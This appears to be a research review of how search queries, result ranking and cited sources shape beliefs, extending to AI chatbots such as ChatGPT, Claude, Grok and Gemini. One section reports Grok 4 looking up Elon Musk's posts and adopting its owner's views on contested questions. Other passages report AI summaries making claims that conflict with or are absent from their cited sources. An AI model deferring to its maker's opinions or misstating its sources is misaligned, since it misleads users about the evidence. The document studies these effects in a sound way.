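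In the first part, the researchers asked 768 people for their views on six topics, including caffeine, nuclear energy and crime, and then for a search term they would use to learn more. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated the direction of each term. Depending on the topic, between 9% and 34% of terms favored one side or the other. The direction of the terms correlated only weakly with people's prior beliefs (0.13 to 0.24). When another group picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation was 0.34. Only 8% of that group said they had worded the search to confirm what they believed, and excluding those people barely changed the result.

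To test the second part, the researchers told some people to search Google for "Nuclear energy is good" and others to search for "Nuclear energy is bad", then asked everyone to rate nuclear energy. The two groups' average opinions differed by 1.39 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average). This was the largest gap among the six topics, and the smallest was 0.29, for crime rates. A separate check ruled out the wording itself as the cause, because people who saw identical results under different caffeine queries did not differ in their beliefs.

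The effect can extend to behaviour. In a study of 346 students in the Netherlands, 52% of those who had searched for caffeine's health benefits chose a caffeinated energy drink to take home instead of a decaffeinated one, compared with 36% of those who had searched for its risks.

These experiments show the effect that opposite queries can have, but people's own queries usually have a smaller effect because most people do not type such slanted terms. In a further study of 751 people, some searched for caffeine's health effects in their own words, while others had to use the broad query "caffeine health benefits and risks". Each extra point of prior belief predicted an extra 0.64 points of final belief among those who used their own words, and 0.55 among those who used the broad query. The direction of the search term accounted for only 0.045 of that 0.64, so narrow queries explained a small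 part of why beliefs about caffeine persisted.

### Prompting users and broadening results

Leung and Urminsky then looked for remedies. Asking people to search a second time did not weaken the link between their initial and final beliefs, although with 130 participants the study could have missed a modest benefit. In another study, some people were asked before searching to consider how the opposite search term might have changed their beliefs. This reduced the gap in beliefs between those who searched for caffeine's benefits and those who searched for its risks by about half, from 1.67 to 0.87 points on a seven-point scale.

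The researchers had more success when they changed the results without telling participants. In one study, 193 people typed their own queries about caffeine into a custom search engine. Half saw the usual top ten Google results. The other half saw those results alternating with results for "caffeine health risks and benefits", and their final opinion of caffeine was half a point more favourable. In a similar study on whether thinking abilities decline with age, balanced results raised the average rating from 3.28 to 3.88. People did not find the broader results less useful or relevant.

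Leung and Urminsky conclude that changing the algorithm to return broader results works better than prompting users. Their evidence for this comparison is indirect because they measured the prompt's effect by how far it closed a gap between two groups, and the effect of broader results by how far they moved an average. The studies also did not check whether users' new beliefs were more accurate. Giving both sides equal space can mislead people when the better pages favour one side, and Leung and Urminsky warn that broader results could expose some users to more misinformation.

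### When the results arrive as an AI answer

A chatbot could weaken these effects by combining both sides in one reply, or strengthen them by showing users fewer sources. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, another paper from Epstein's group, describes an experiment that added a direct-answer box to biased results. With the box, VMP rose from 44.1% to 48.7%, a difference that could be due to chance, but people clicked an average of 3.35 results instead of 4.25.

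Leung and Urminsky showed 774 people answers that ChatGPT, running the older GPT-3.5, had given to opposite queries. The answers mentioned the other side, but readers' opinions still diverged. The gap was 0.50 standard deviations for nuclear energy, much smaller than the 1.39 with Google. For crime, the gap was larger than with Google, and for petrol prices it was almost the same. Different people took part in the two sets of studies, so the comparison is only rough.

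The chatbot's instructions also affected people's opinions. In another study, the researchers built two chatbots on ChatGPT and let 793 people ask about age and mental ability in their own words. They told one chatbot to give the most relevant and accurate answer, and the other to give a balanced answer with several perspectives. Both had a limit of about 250 words. People who used the balanced chatbot had a more positive view of ageing afterwards (3.98 compared with 3.40) and found it just as useful.

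Microsoft's AI-assisted Bing, then running on GPT-4, broadened some queries before running them. For example, when a user entered "nuclear energy is good", it searched for "nuclear energy pros and cons". But 296 people who used it to learn about caffeine still showed the narrow search effect.

Chatbots may also change what people ask. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) gave 115 Americans one of three systems: a conventional search engine, a chatbot based on GPT-4, or the same chatbot with links to its sources. All three drew on the same 47 documents about a contested policy, such as universal health care. Of these documents, 18 were in favour, 20 were against and nine were neutral. Participants made at least three queries and then wrote a short essay.

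For each person, the researchers subtracted the percentage of queries that opposed their existing view from the percentage that supported it. The average difference was 1.5 percentage points with conventional search, 15.0 with the chatbot and 16.2 with the chatbot that gave links. People made about three and a half queries each, so for every two chatbot users there was roughly one more supporting query than opposing ones. The chatbot did not change reported attitudes or make essays more one-sided. But when participants later read two new articles, chatbot users showed a stronger preference than search engine users for the one that matched their view.

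In a second experiment with 213 people, Sharma and colleagues had the chatbot express opinions. People made even more confirming queries when the chatbot shared their view. In a longer conversation, each agreeable answer could encourage another one-sided question, but the sessions were too short to show this. These chatbot experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, so the effects may be larger or smaller with the systems of late 2026.

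### What could apply to a model that reads results

Some causes of the search engine manipulation effect depend on human habits. People get tired, stop scrolling and rarely visit the second page, whereas a model can receive twenty results at once and process them all in seconds. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* attributes trust in top results partly to daily experience, since a search for a simple fact nearly always puts the right answer first. A model doesn't have this daily experience, but it may have learned a similar preference in training.

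Rank could still influence a model by affecting which pages it opens. If it reads only the top three of twenty results in full, its evidence is as one-sided as that of a person who never scrolls. When all the documents are already in the model's input, their order can matter only if the model gives more weight to some positions than to others. Experimenters can test this by shuffling the documents and changing nothing else. Draws and colleagues studied people, so their result does not settle the question for models, which process text differently.

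The effect of narrow queries seems more likely to carry over to AI models, because a search tool returns different pages for "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad" whether a person or a model enters them. A model may copy a slant from the user's question or add one from its own initial leaning. It may also remove the slant, as Bing sometimes did. The weak correlations between people's beliefs and their search terms don't show how often models copy, add or remove a slant, so researchers need to record the queries models run.

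The same distinction affects the remedies. Broader queries and alternating results change the evidence itself, so they could help a model as well as a person. Warnings work only if the reader responds to them, and a model warned that its results favour one side might discount them by the right amount, discount them too much or ignore the warning.

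## What records of deployed systems show about searching

A finished answer rarely shows the model's search queries or how many pages they returned, so researchers need records of the searches themselves. Amani and colleagues obtained such records by recruiting 613 people to request their chat histories and donate them. European data protection law entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds on them. The collection contains 171,264 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, although ChatGPT accounts for 84% of them.

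Most replies in these conversations involved no search. ChatGPT searched before 6.1% of its replies, Grok before 5.6%, DeepSeek before 4.8% and Claude before 2.6%. These figures are averages over the whole period the histories cover, and the share rose over time on all four platforms. The figures can't be used to rank the chatbots, because people asked each one different things.

### Whether the model searches

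To compare models more fairly, Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 opening messages from the ChatGPT histories to four models released between February and May 2026, using the companies' programming interfaces (APIs). GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 of the messages, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 584, Grok-4.3 on 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. If someone used these messages to compare the stances of "search-enabled" models, most of GPT-5.3-chat's answers would be written without searching and most of Claude's after searching.

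Half of the 1,000 messages had originally triggered a search in ChatGPT, so 140 is surprisingly low. The cause is unclear because the original conversations involved many different models, and a model may receive different instructions on the website than through the API. Still, an audit run through the API may find much less searching than ordinary users get.

One possible reason for the differences between models is the instructions in their system prompts. Amani and colleagues tested this on three OpenAI models whose system prompts outsiders had extracted and published. They copied the search instructions from each model's prompt, gave them to the other two models, and sent the same 1,000 messages again. The table shows how many of the messages each model searched on.

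| Model | With GPT-5.3-chat's instructions | With GPT-4.1-mini's instructions | With o4-mini's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 145 | 169 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 407 | 417 | 440 |
| o4-mini | 478 | 640 | 634 |

Giving o4-mini GPT-5.3-chat's instructions cut its searches from 634 to 478. Under those same instructions, GPT-5.3-chat searched on only 140 messages, so most of the difference in how often the two searched comes from the models rather than the prompt's wording. The test covered only OpenAI's models, so it does not explain why Claude searched so much more often than GPT-5.3-chat.

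Searching did not always improve the models' answers. Amani and colleagues took the messages on which each model had searched, had the model answer them again with search off, and used another AI model to score both sets of answers. GPT-5.3-chat averaged 3.50 out of 5 for factual accuracy with search and 2.81 without. Claude averaged 3.29 with search and 3.41 without. The difference for Claude is small, and in a check of 30 answers the AI scorer came within one point of the human raters only two-thirds of the time. The researchers did not score stance, so the test doesn't show whether searching changed the models' positions.

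### From the question to the query

In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the queries ChatGPT sends to its search tool. They recorded the data that the ChatGPT website sends to a user's browser while it prepares an answer, which includes the executed queries and the pages found. Between March and July 2026, they asked four versions of ChatGPT up to 80 real user questions, half in Chinese and half in English, and repeated most of them 20 times. ChatGPT replies quickly in its "Instant" settings and reasons at length before replying in its "Thinking" setting.

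| ChatGPT setting | Questions | Queries per answer | Answers with more than one round of searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 Instant | 32 | 2.36 | 17.4% |
| 5.3 Instant | 80 | 1.06 | 5.5% |
| 5.4 Thinking | 30 | 11.82 | 71.3% |
| 5.5 Instant | 80 | 1.45 | 3.8% |

OpenAI withdrew two of the settings before the researchers had finished, so only 5.3 Instant and 5.5 Instant answered the same full set of questions, but the range is still wide. When a model makes about one query per answer, everything it reads depends on how that query is worded. None of the recorded 5.3 and 5.5 queries repeated the user's question exactly.

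Jiang and colleagues found that the Thinking setting narrowed its search in later rounds, although it had more chances to broaden it. In the first round, 25.1% of its queries used an operator that restricts results to one named website, compared with 54.7% in later rounds. Such a query fixes the source before the search tool ranks any results. This can be a sensible way to check an official figure, but it also makes the evidence depend more on the model's view of which websites matter.

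The language of the queries changed between versions too. When the question was in Chinese, 5.2 Instant searched in both Chinese and English in 96.8% of runs, while 5.3 and 5.5 Instant searched only in English in 67.0% and 69.6% of runs. A person who asks in Chinese about a dispute between China and a neighbour could get an answer in Chinese drawn entirely from English-language pages. Alali and colleagues found that models tend to favour the side whose language the prompt uses, and English-only searching might weaken or reverse that tendency. Jiang and colleagues did not measure stance, and they could not see the queries for 16% of the 5.3 runs.

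Amani and colleagues traced where the words in the queries came from. In the first round of searching, about 80% of the terms appeared earlier in the conversation and 30% in the user's latest message, with some counted under both. If a user complains about nuclear waste for ten messages and then sends a neutral one, the resulting search may still use words from the complaints. Audits that send single questions, as the 1,000-message test did, would miss this.

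In later rounds, the model could also take query words from pages it had already found, as in the loop Xiao, Wang and colleagues described. The evidence for this is mixed. In the donated histories, search results added few new words on ChatGPT and Claude, where the conversation remained the main source, but considerably more on Grok. Ning, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Search in the Wild*, analysed 14.44 million requests that AI agents sent to an open research search service, and found that on average 54% of newly added query terms appeared in text the agent had already retrieved. Neither method proves where a word came from. For example, "reactor" appears on nearly every page about nuclear power, but a model could add it to a query without having read any of them.

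Some query terms come from what the model learned in training. *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) replayed 651 commercial questions about American home internet through OpenAI's API, using the small model GPT-5.4 nano. The model rewrote the question into new queries for every answer and inserted the names of brands it already knew. On a political question, the equivalent would be inserting the name of a familiar party, campaign group or politician, as one chatbot did publicly in July 2025.

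### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's posts

xAI, the company owned by Elon Musk, released its model Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Grok could search both the web and Musk's social network X, and it displayed a summary of its reasoning as it worked. Within two days, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own.

Willison (2025) recorded one case in full in *Grok*, a post on his programming blog. He asked Grok whom it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict and demanded a one-word answer. Grok's displayed reasoning included statements that the topic was controversial and that a search might help. Grok then searched the web for Musk's stance and searched X for "from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Gaza OR Hamas)", a query that returns only Musk's own posts. The two searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts, and Grok answered "Israel".

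Another user asked the same question and got the answer "Palestine". In that run, Grok searched X and then the web for its own earlier statements instead of Musk's.

The data scientist Jeremy Howard had been the first to document Grok consulting Musk's views. In his test on the same conflict, 54 of Grok's 64 citations referred to those views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes a line from Grok's displayed reasoning: "As Grok, built by xAI, alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered." Users saw the behaviour in new chats, so earlier messages about Musk did not cause it.

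Grok also searched for Musk's views on other topics, but not consistently. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) reports that when asked whether humans should colonise Mars, Grok looked up Musk's latest posts and gave his opinion as its main response. When asked whom it supported for mayor of New York, it checked the polls, found that Musk's recent posts did not mention the race, and said that one candidate's proposals could conflict with Musk's vision. In most of AFP's tests, Grok did not cite Musk. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) lists abortion, immigration and the First Amendment among the topics that prompted such searches, while a question about the best type of mango did not.

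Willison thought a hidden instruction was unlikely, though it would be the simplest explanation. Grok readily repeated its system prompt, which did not mention Musk and instructed the model to "search for a distribution of sources that represents all parties/stakeholders" on controversial questions. His best guess was that Grok could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, and so searched for Musk's views when asked for its own. Grok's response to a change of wording fits this explanation. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok ran three web searches and two searches on X, ignored the one-word limit, and produced a long answer with a table of arguments for each side.

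On 15 July xAI gave much the same account. It said that when users asked Grok for its opinion, the model reasoned that an AI has none, but because it identified itself as xAI's product, it searched for what the company or Musk had said in order to align with them. According to The Decoder, xAI had already changed the system prompt by 13 July, adding a note that Grok should not automatically take its preferences from its developers' public statements and that a fix to the underlying model was in progress. Another line, added by 15 July, required answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. New instructions do not always override a model's habits, as the swap between OpenAI's models showed, so a proper test of the fix would repeat the same questions many times before and after it.

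Grok certainly ran these queries, since several people reproduced them independently. The reports are much weaker evidence of how often it did so, because they describe few runs and people tend to share the striking ones.

### The same question asked again

The two opposite answers from Grok raise the question of how much any search changes when someone repeats it. A common measure is Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of pages two searches have in common by the number of different pages they found between them:

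J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose a model answers the nuclear question twice and retrieves ten pages each time, and five of those pages appear in both sets. The two runs found 15 different pages in total, so J = 5/15 = 0.33, even though half of each set is the same. For two sets of equal size, a score of 0.30 means that about 46% of the pages in each set are also in the other.

Jiang and colleagues ran the same questions repeatedly and found that the average overlap in retrieved pages between runs was 0.303 for ChatGPT 5.3 Instant and 0.292 for 5.5 Instant. When they compared websites instead of pages, the overlap rose to about 0.40, because ChatGPT often found a different page on the same site. Over 20 runs, 5.5 Instant retrieved an average of 132 different pages per question. Of these, 44.5% appeared in only one run, and 7.7% appeared in 14 or more.

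Other products vary to a similar extent. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) reports that the websites cited in repeated answers overlap by about 0.30 for Gemini, 0.40 for OpenAI's SearchGPT and 0.50 for the AI search engine Perplexity. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) tracked cited sources from January to March 2026 and found that they kept changing substantially from day to day. The changes also accumulate. Chen and Koudas compared how often ChatGPT cited different pages of the same website in separate two-week periods. Periods two weeks apart shared 40% of the variation between pages, and periods ten weeks apart shared only 14%.

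Trivial changes to a query add to the variation in sources. Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, made cosmetic edits to queries. For Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its ordinary results, the rank-biased overlap between source lists fell from about 0.69 when the same query was run twice to 0.49 after an edit. Google's conventional search was more consistent between runs than either of the AI systems they tested.

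A low overlap doesn't have to mean an unstable stance, but the text of the answers often varies too. For *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) collected 60,000 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in July 2026. They ran each of 200 prompts 50 times on each product, for both Germany and the United States. The prompts called for lists, such as recommended board games or the warning signs of an illness. Two answers to the same prompt named different first items 32% of the time. Lists were less stable when the prompt was subjective, which suggests that answers to contested questions may be unstable too, though recommending board games is very different from taking a position on nuclear power.

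### What each platform's search tool returns

Answers can differ more between products than between runs of the same product. In *Ask Again*, ChatGPT and Gemini always named the same sport first when asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka. Perplexity never listed that sport and gave the same three others every time. Repeating the question on one product would not have revealed the disagreement.

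Part of the reason is that each chatbot uses a different search tool. In the donated histories that Amani and colleagues studied, ChatGPT's tool returned an average of 14 results per query, Claude's and Grok's about nine, and DeepSeek's between five and six. Reddit and YouTube supplied the most results on ChatGPT and Grok, and also ranked highly on DeepSeek. Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media and shopping site, was prominent on DeepSeek and absent elsewhere. Claude's results included many sites for programmers, such as GitHub and Stack Overflow. According to the paper's main text, Reddit and YouTube never appeared in Claude's results, but an appendix lists both among the dominant sites on all four platforms.

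Some of this difference may arise because Claude's users ask more about programming. That can't explain why the platforms still differed when each received the same 1,000 messages. In that test, ten websites supplied 47.8% of ChatGPT's results and 29% of Grok's. But each model wrote its own queries, so the test measures the combined effect of the query and the search tool. Comparing the tools alone would require sending them all the same query.

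These preferences could affect answers to contested questions even if no tool favours a side. An answer about a proposed reactor will reflect the views of whoever posts on Reddit if it draws on threads there, or official forecasts if it draws on government reports. There is separate evidence on the political leaning of the outlets that AI systems cite.

Products from the same company can return different search results. Jiang and colleagues asked the same 80 questions on the ChatGPT website, through OpenAI's API and in Google Search. Of the pages cited on the website, only 28.3% for ChatGPT 5.3 Instant and 26.2% for 5.5 Instant also appeared in the API or Google results. An auditor who studies the API because it is cheaper and easier to automate is therefore studying a different set of sources from the one the public gets. Tests on the website can also be disrupted by unannounced model changes.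 In two of the researchers' sessions, ChatGPT switched to another model without notice after 14 and 16 successful runs.

### Pages read but not cited

In the donated histories, every platform cited far fewer pages than its searches returned. Grok cited 1.8% of the retrieved pages, ChatGPT 13.3%, Claude 19.9% and DeepSeek 34.1%. Many of the uncited pages were probably irrelevant, but not all. Amani and colleagues split answers into claims and had AI models check each claim against the cited pages, then against the other retrieved pages. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims had support only in pages the answer did not cite. The model did not necessarily take those claims from the uncited pages, since they could have come from its training.

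Wikipedia may be one source that models use without naming. *Understanding political bias and information transparency in the age of AI*, a blog post of 14 January 2026, describes a study in progress that gave ChatGPT politically charged prompts about leading figures in the United States, Britain and Europe. The researchers recorded the queries and web addresses behind each answer, and also asked ChatGPT to rate its sources. The post reports, without giving numbers, that ChatGPT repeatedly opened Wikipedia but rarely cited it, and usually rated it untrustworthy.

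The post attributes ChatGPT's consistent ratings to something it learned in training about which sources are reliable, and calls this a form of bias. A more innocent possibility is that ChatGPT does what students often do, which is to start with Wikipedia, follow its references and cite those. ChatGPT also doesn't avoid citing Wikipedia in general. About 5% of its citations in the donated histories were to pages its searches had not returned, and Wikipedia dominated that group. Whatever the reason, an auditor who rated only the cited pages would miss any influence Wikipedia had on the answer.

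### Would a different query have changed the answer?

Logs can show that a model typed a slanted query and then gave a slanted answer, but they seldom show that the query caused the answer. A model already inclined against nuclear power might search for "cost overruns" and conclude "no", but it might have concluded "no" after any other search. Similarly, Grok 4 might have answered "Israel" without reading any of Musk's posts. Willison's second wording changed the question as well as the searches, so it does not settle whether the searches affected the answer.

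Natural variation between runs gives a partial test of how much searching affects answers. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues compared ChatGPT answers that happened to use the same query and cite the same websites. The lists in these answers had an average rank-biased overlap of 0.82, compared with 0.73 for all pairs of answers to the same prompt. Answers were more alike when the searches matched, but they still varied considerably. Some of that variation may come from different pages on the same websites, and some from randomness in how models generate text.

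Chen and Koudas found a stronger link between retrieval and citation. Whether ChatGPT's own search retrieved a page explained 32% of the variation in how often it cited different pages of the same website, while the pages' content and layout explained 2.8%. This link is expected because a model must usually find a page before it can cite it, and a cited page may not change the answer's position. Amani and colleagues deliberately swapped the search instructions, but they measured whether the model searched, not the position it took.

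## Which sources AI search systems cite

Citations are the easiest part of an AI search to study, because anyone who gets an answer can see them. In a citation audit, researchers send questions to one or more AI systems, collect the links in each answer, and look up each link's domain (such as bbc.com) in a database of ratings. Many also send the same questions to an ordinary search engine, to check whether any lean comes from the AI system or was already present in the search results.

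Political ratings of outlets come in two main kinds. Audience ratings, such as the one Robertson and colleagues used to audit Google, depend on who shares an outlet's links. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, used one built from more than 1.5 million Twitter accounts matched to American voter records. Both ratings run from −1 (Democratic) to +1 (Republican), and Yang counted outlets below −0.33 as left-leaning and those above +0.33 as right-leaning. Editorial ratings come from people who assess the outlet itself. Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a website used in several audits, sorts outlets into seven categories from extreme left to extreme right and also rates their factual accuracy. For reliability, some researchers use a score from 0 to 1 that combines several expert and public ratings. Reuters scores 1.000, the New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407.

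Audits often measure concentration with the Gini index:

G = Σ Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄), summed over all pairs of outlets i and j

Here xᵢ is the number of citations outlet i receives, n is the number of outlets and x̄ is the average number of citations per outlet. G is 0 if every outlet receives the same number and approaches 1 if a few receive nearly all. A higher G does not always mean less variety. If a system cites four outlets five times each, G is 0. If it also cites four more outlets once each, G rises to 0.33, although the system now cites twice as many outlets.

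### How concentrated the citations are

Yang's data come from AI Search Arena, a platform where people ask a question and choose the better of two AI search models' answers. The 24,069 conversations date from March to May 2025 and involve 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. The models' answers contain 366,087 citations, and the table covers the 9% that go to news outlets.

| Provider | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets | High-reliability outlets | Share of the 20 most-cited outlets | Gini index |
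|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 0.3% | 96.2% | 67.3% | 0.83 |
| Google | 26.3% | 0.8% | 92.2% | 31.9% | 0.69 |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 1.2% | 89.7% | 28.5% | 0.77 |

Reuters received 22.8% of the OpenAI models' news citations. Perplexity cited more outlets than Google (1,430 compared with 881) but has a higher Gini index, meaning its citations were spread less evenly, because it cited many outlets only once or twice. Models from the same company cited very similar outlets, while models from different companies often had few outlets in common.

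AI systems draw on fewer outlets than ordinary search in some comparisons but not in others. Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, asked three models for the ten latest articles on each of 24 topics, every evening for a week in May 2025. Google News returned articles from an average of 19.8 different outlets per topic, Gemini 2.0 Flash from 15.2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 13.1 and GPT-4o-mini from 11.1. The difference between Gemini and Google News could be due to chance. Only GPT-4o-mini had a significantly higher Gini index than Google News, meaning that its articles were spread less evenly across outlets.

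A larger study suggests the opposite. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI search systems with Google and Bing on 55,936 queries, most of them drawn from topics trending in the United States in July and August 2025. The AI answers cited an average of 4.3 pages, while ordinary results pages listed 10.3. Across all queries, however, the AI systems spread their citations slightly more evenly across domains, and 37% of all the domains appeared only in AI answers. Someone who reads one AI answer therefore sees fewer sources, but the sources vary more from question to question. Zhang and colleagues also included every kind of website, while Minici and colleagues asked only for news.

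Current models still differ widely in what they cite. For *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five models the same question about each of the 35 Senate contests every day in the 18 days before the US midterm elections of November 2026, collecting over 15,750 answers. Two models answering the same question on the same day usually shared less than 10% of their sources. About a quarter of GPT's citations went to government websites and almost a fifth to the candidates' own campaign sites. Claude almost never cited either, and more than half of its citations went to news. The most-cited news outlet was AP for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, PBS for Gemini and the New York Times for Grok.

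Part of the difference comes from what the models search for. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in 6%, whereas GPT and Gemini mostly did the reverse. Campaign sites, like the party websites that AI models have cited in Japan, openly argue for one side. But MBFC rates only news sites, so an audit that relies on its ratings would leave citations of campaign and party sites out of its average.

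Business deals may also affect which sources are cited. Minici and colleagues listed 68 outlets with public partnerships with OpenAI, and found that GPT-4o-mini ranked them higher and cited them more than the other systems did. This could be favouritism, or the partnerships might give OpenAI's search tool access to articles that other publishers withhold.

### The political leaning of the cited outlets

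The left lean in Yang's data is fairly mild. Between 73% and 85% of each provider's news citations went to centrist outlets. Most of the rest went to left-leaning outlets, and almost none went to right-leaning ones. The pattern persisted after Yang controlled for the question's topic, the user's country and the answer's length, which Yang takes as a sign that it comes more from the systems than from the questions. However, most of the questions were about subjects such as technology and entertainment, so the data are weak evidence of how the models treat contested political questions.

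Zhang and colleagues used MBFC's scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right) and found that all eight systems, including Google and Bing, cited left-leaning sources on average. An AI system could therefore get much of its lean from the search engine it uses. Gemini 2.5 Flash stood out because 6.4% of its rated citations scored below −5. Grok 3 balanced its sources least often, with an average of exactly 0 in only 16% of its answers. This test is strict, since an answer that cites a single outlet rated −1 would fail it. These figures also exclude many answers, because 82% of Grok's and 38% of Gemini's cited nothing.

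Other studies found that some AI systems cite sources that are, on average, to the right of those in ordinary search. Minici and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose more right-leaning outlets than Google News did, while Gemini 2.0 Flash chose slightly more left-leaning ones. One possible reason is that Google News gave more prominence to the New York Times and the Guardian. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran real users' search queries through Google in 2024 and 2025 and found that its AI Overviews cited fewer left-leaning outlets, and more centrist and right-leaning ones, than its ordinary results did. A system can cite sources to the right of Google's and still lean left overall, so these findings are compatible with a left-leaning average. The studies disagree on whether AI increases or reduces the lean of ordinary search.

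Information about the user may also affect which sources a model cites. Minici and colleagues described the user as left-wing or right-wing, rich or poor, and so on, but none of these descriptions significantly changed the outlets cited. By contrast, *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) reports that an AI agent choosing from a supplied pool of articles cited more right-leaning ones when the user was a Republican or distrusted the media. The study's main score treats an answer with one right-leaning citation the same as one with three. When the researcher gave short citation lists less weight, both effects remained, and a small leftward shift for Democrats became statistically significant.

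### Reliability and pages written by AI

The evidence on Google's AI Overviews conflicts. Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited more low-credibility sources than appeared in ordinary results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found the reverse across 55,393 trending queries run in March and April 2026. On the credibility scale from 0 to 1, sources in AI Overviews averaged 0.732 and those on the first page of ordinary results averaged 0.645. The two teams used different queries, dates and ratings, so Google may have improved its sources, or the newer scale may make finer distinctions. The 2026 averages exclude the 40% of AI Overview links and 48% of ordinary results that had no rating.

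AI search systems can summarize reliable sources inaccurately. Xu and colleagues split the AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and used an AI model to check each one against the cited pages. They found that 4.1% of the claims conflicted with those pages and another 7.0% did not appear in them. The reliability of the sources had almost no correlation (0.045) with how well they supported the claims.

Some of the pages that AI search systems cite are AI-generated. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could read 19,154 of them, and Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text, classified about 16% of those as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

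The true share of cited pages that are AI-generated is probably higher. Pangram made no errors on 200 texts by humans, but it missed 31.4% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated content. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-generated pages among those cited, about 23% of the cited pages would be AI-generated. Such pages aren't necessarily inaccurate, and some were on government sites. They could still make the evidence less independent, because one model may be citing an argument that another model wrote. Rating domains is unlikely to identify these pages, since two-thirds of the domains with AI-generated pages had only one in the sample.

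Ratings can also miss partisan sites that look like local newspapers. In September 2026, NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings for news sites, audited 168 answers about elections from seven chatbots. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the answers cited at least one such site, and only one answer identified a site as partisan. NewsGuard's business gives it a commercial interest in the result.

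### When Google shows a summary

Google often produces no AI Overview for political searches, so audits of the sources that AI Overviews cite can cover only some of those searches. ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026) describes an Australian study of more than 17,000 Google results from April to June 2025. Nearly half of the searches, which covered political issues, elections, politicians and political news, produced an AI Overview. Weinbrand, who conducted the study, found that searches about issues tended to produce long, detailed summaries, while searches for political news produced shorter ones. The long summaries often had no prominent links beside the text, which makes it harder to trace a claim to its source. Google most often omitted summaries for searches about political figures and sensitive topics, and did not explain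 why.

In the American data of Xu and colleagues, only 7.5% of political queries produced an AI Overview. The wording of the queries may explain much of this low rate. Across all topics, Google produced an AI Overview for 64.7% of queries phrased as questions and for 9.5% of the rest, and trending queries are mostly names and short phrases. So a user who searches for "is nuclear power safe" may get an AI answer when a user who searches for "nuclear power" does not. According to AlgorithmWatch, Google has said that it does not show AI Overviews for news or political topics, but AlgorithmWatch easily got them when it searched for information about the German government.

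### From the leaning of sources to the stance of an answer

The three audits from 2025 didn't measure the stance of the answers, so they don't show that a model which cites left-leaning outlets gives left-leaning answers. In a hypothetical case, two AI systems could cite the same three outlets when asked about building more nuclear power stations, but one could support building them while the other opposes it.

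| Outlet | Source leaning | Page cited by system A | Page cited by system B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing magazine | −0.6 | Reactors cut carbon emissions (for) | Nuclear waste has no safe home (against) |
| News agency | 0.0 | Parliament to vote on reactors (neutral) | Parliament to vote on reactors (neutral) |
| Right-wing newspaper | +0.3 | Reactors reduce reliance on imports (for) | Reactors will cost taxpayers billions (against) |

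The average source leaning is −0.1 for both systems, but the average stance of the cited pages is +0.67 for system A and −0.67 for system B, so A could reasonably answer yes and B no. The answers could differ even with identical pages, because a model can cite a page to reject its argument, or give one outlet more weight than another because of its name.

The rating scales are also a poor guide to where outlets outside the United States stand in their own countries' politics. Yang's scale counts the Chinese portal sina.com.cn and the Russian business site rbc.ru as left-leaning, because the American Twitter users who shared them were mostly Democrats. It puts the Guardian in the centre.

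Results can differ when outlets are rated on a local scale. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) used a representative national survey to rate Icelandic outlets by the politics of their audiences. When an AI information service searched the web, 57% of its citations to the surveyed outlets went to ones with right-leaning audiences. It did not cite RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source, in any of 287 answers. However, the 57% is based on only 153 citations, spread over nine outlets.

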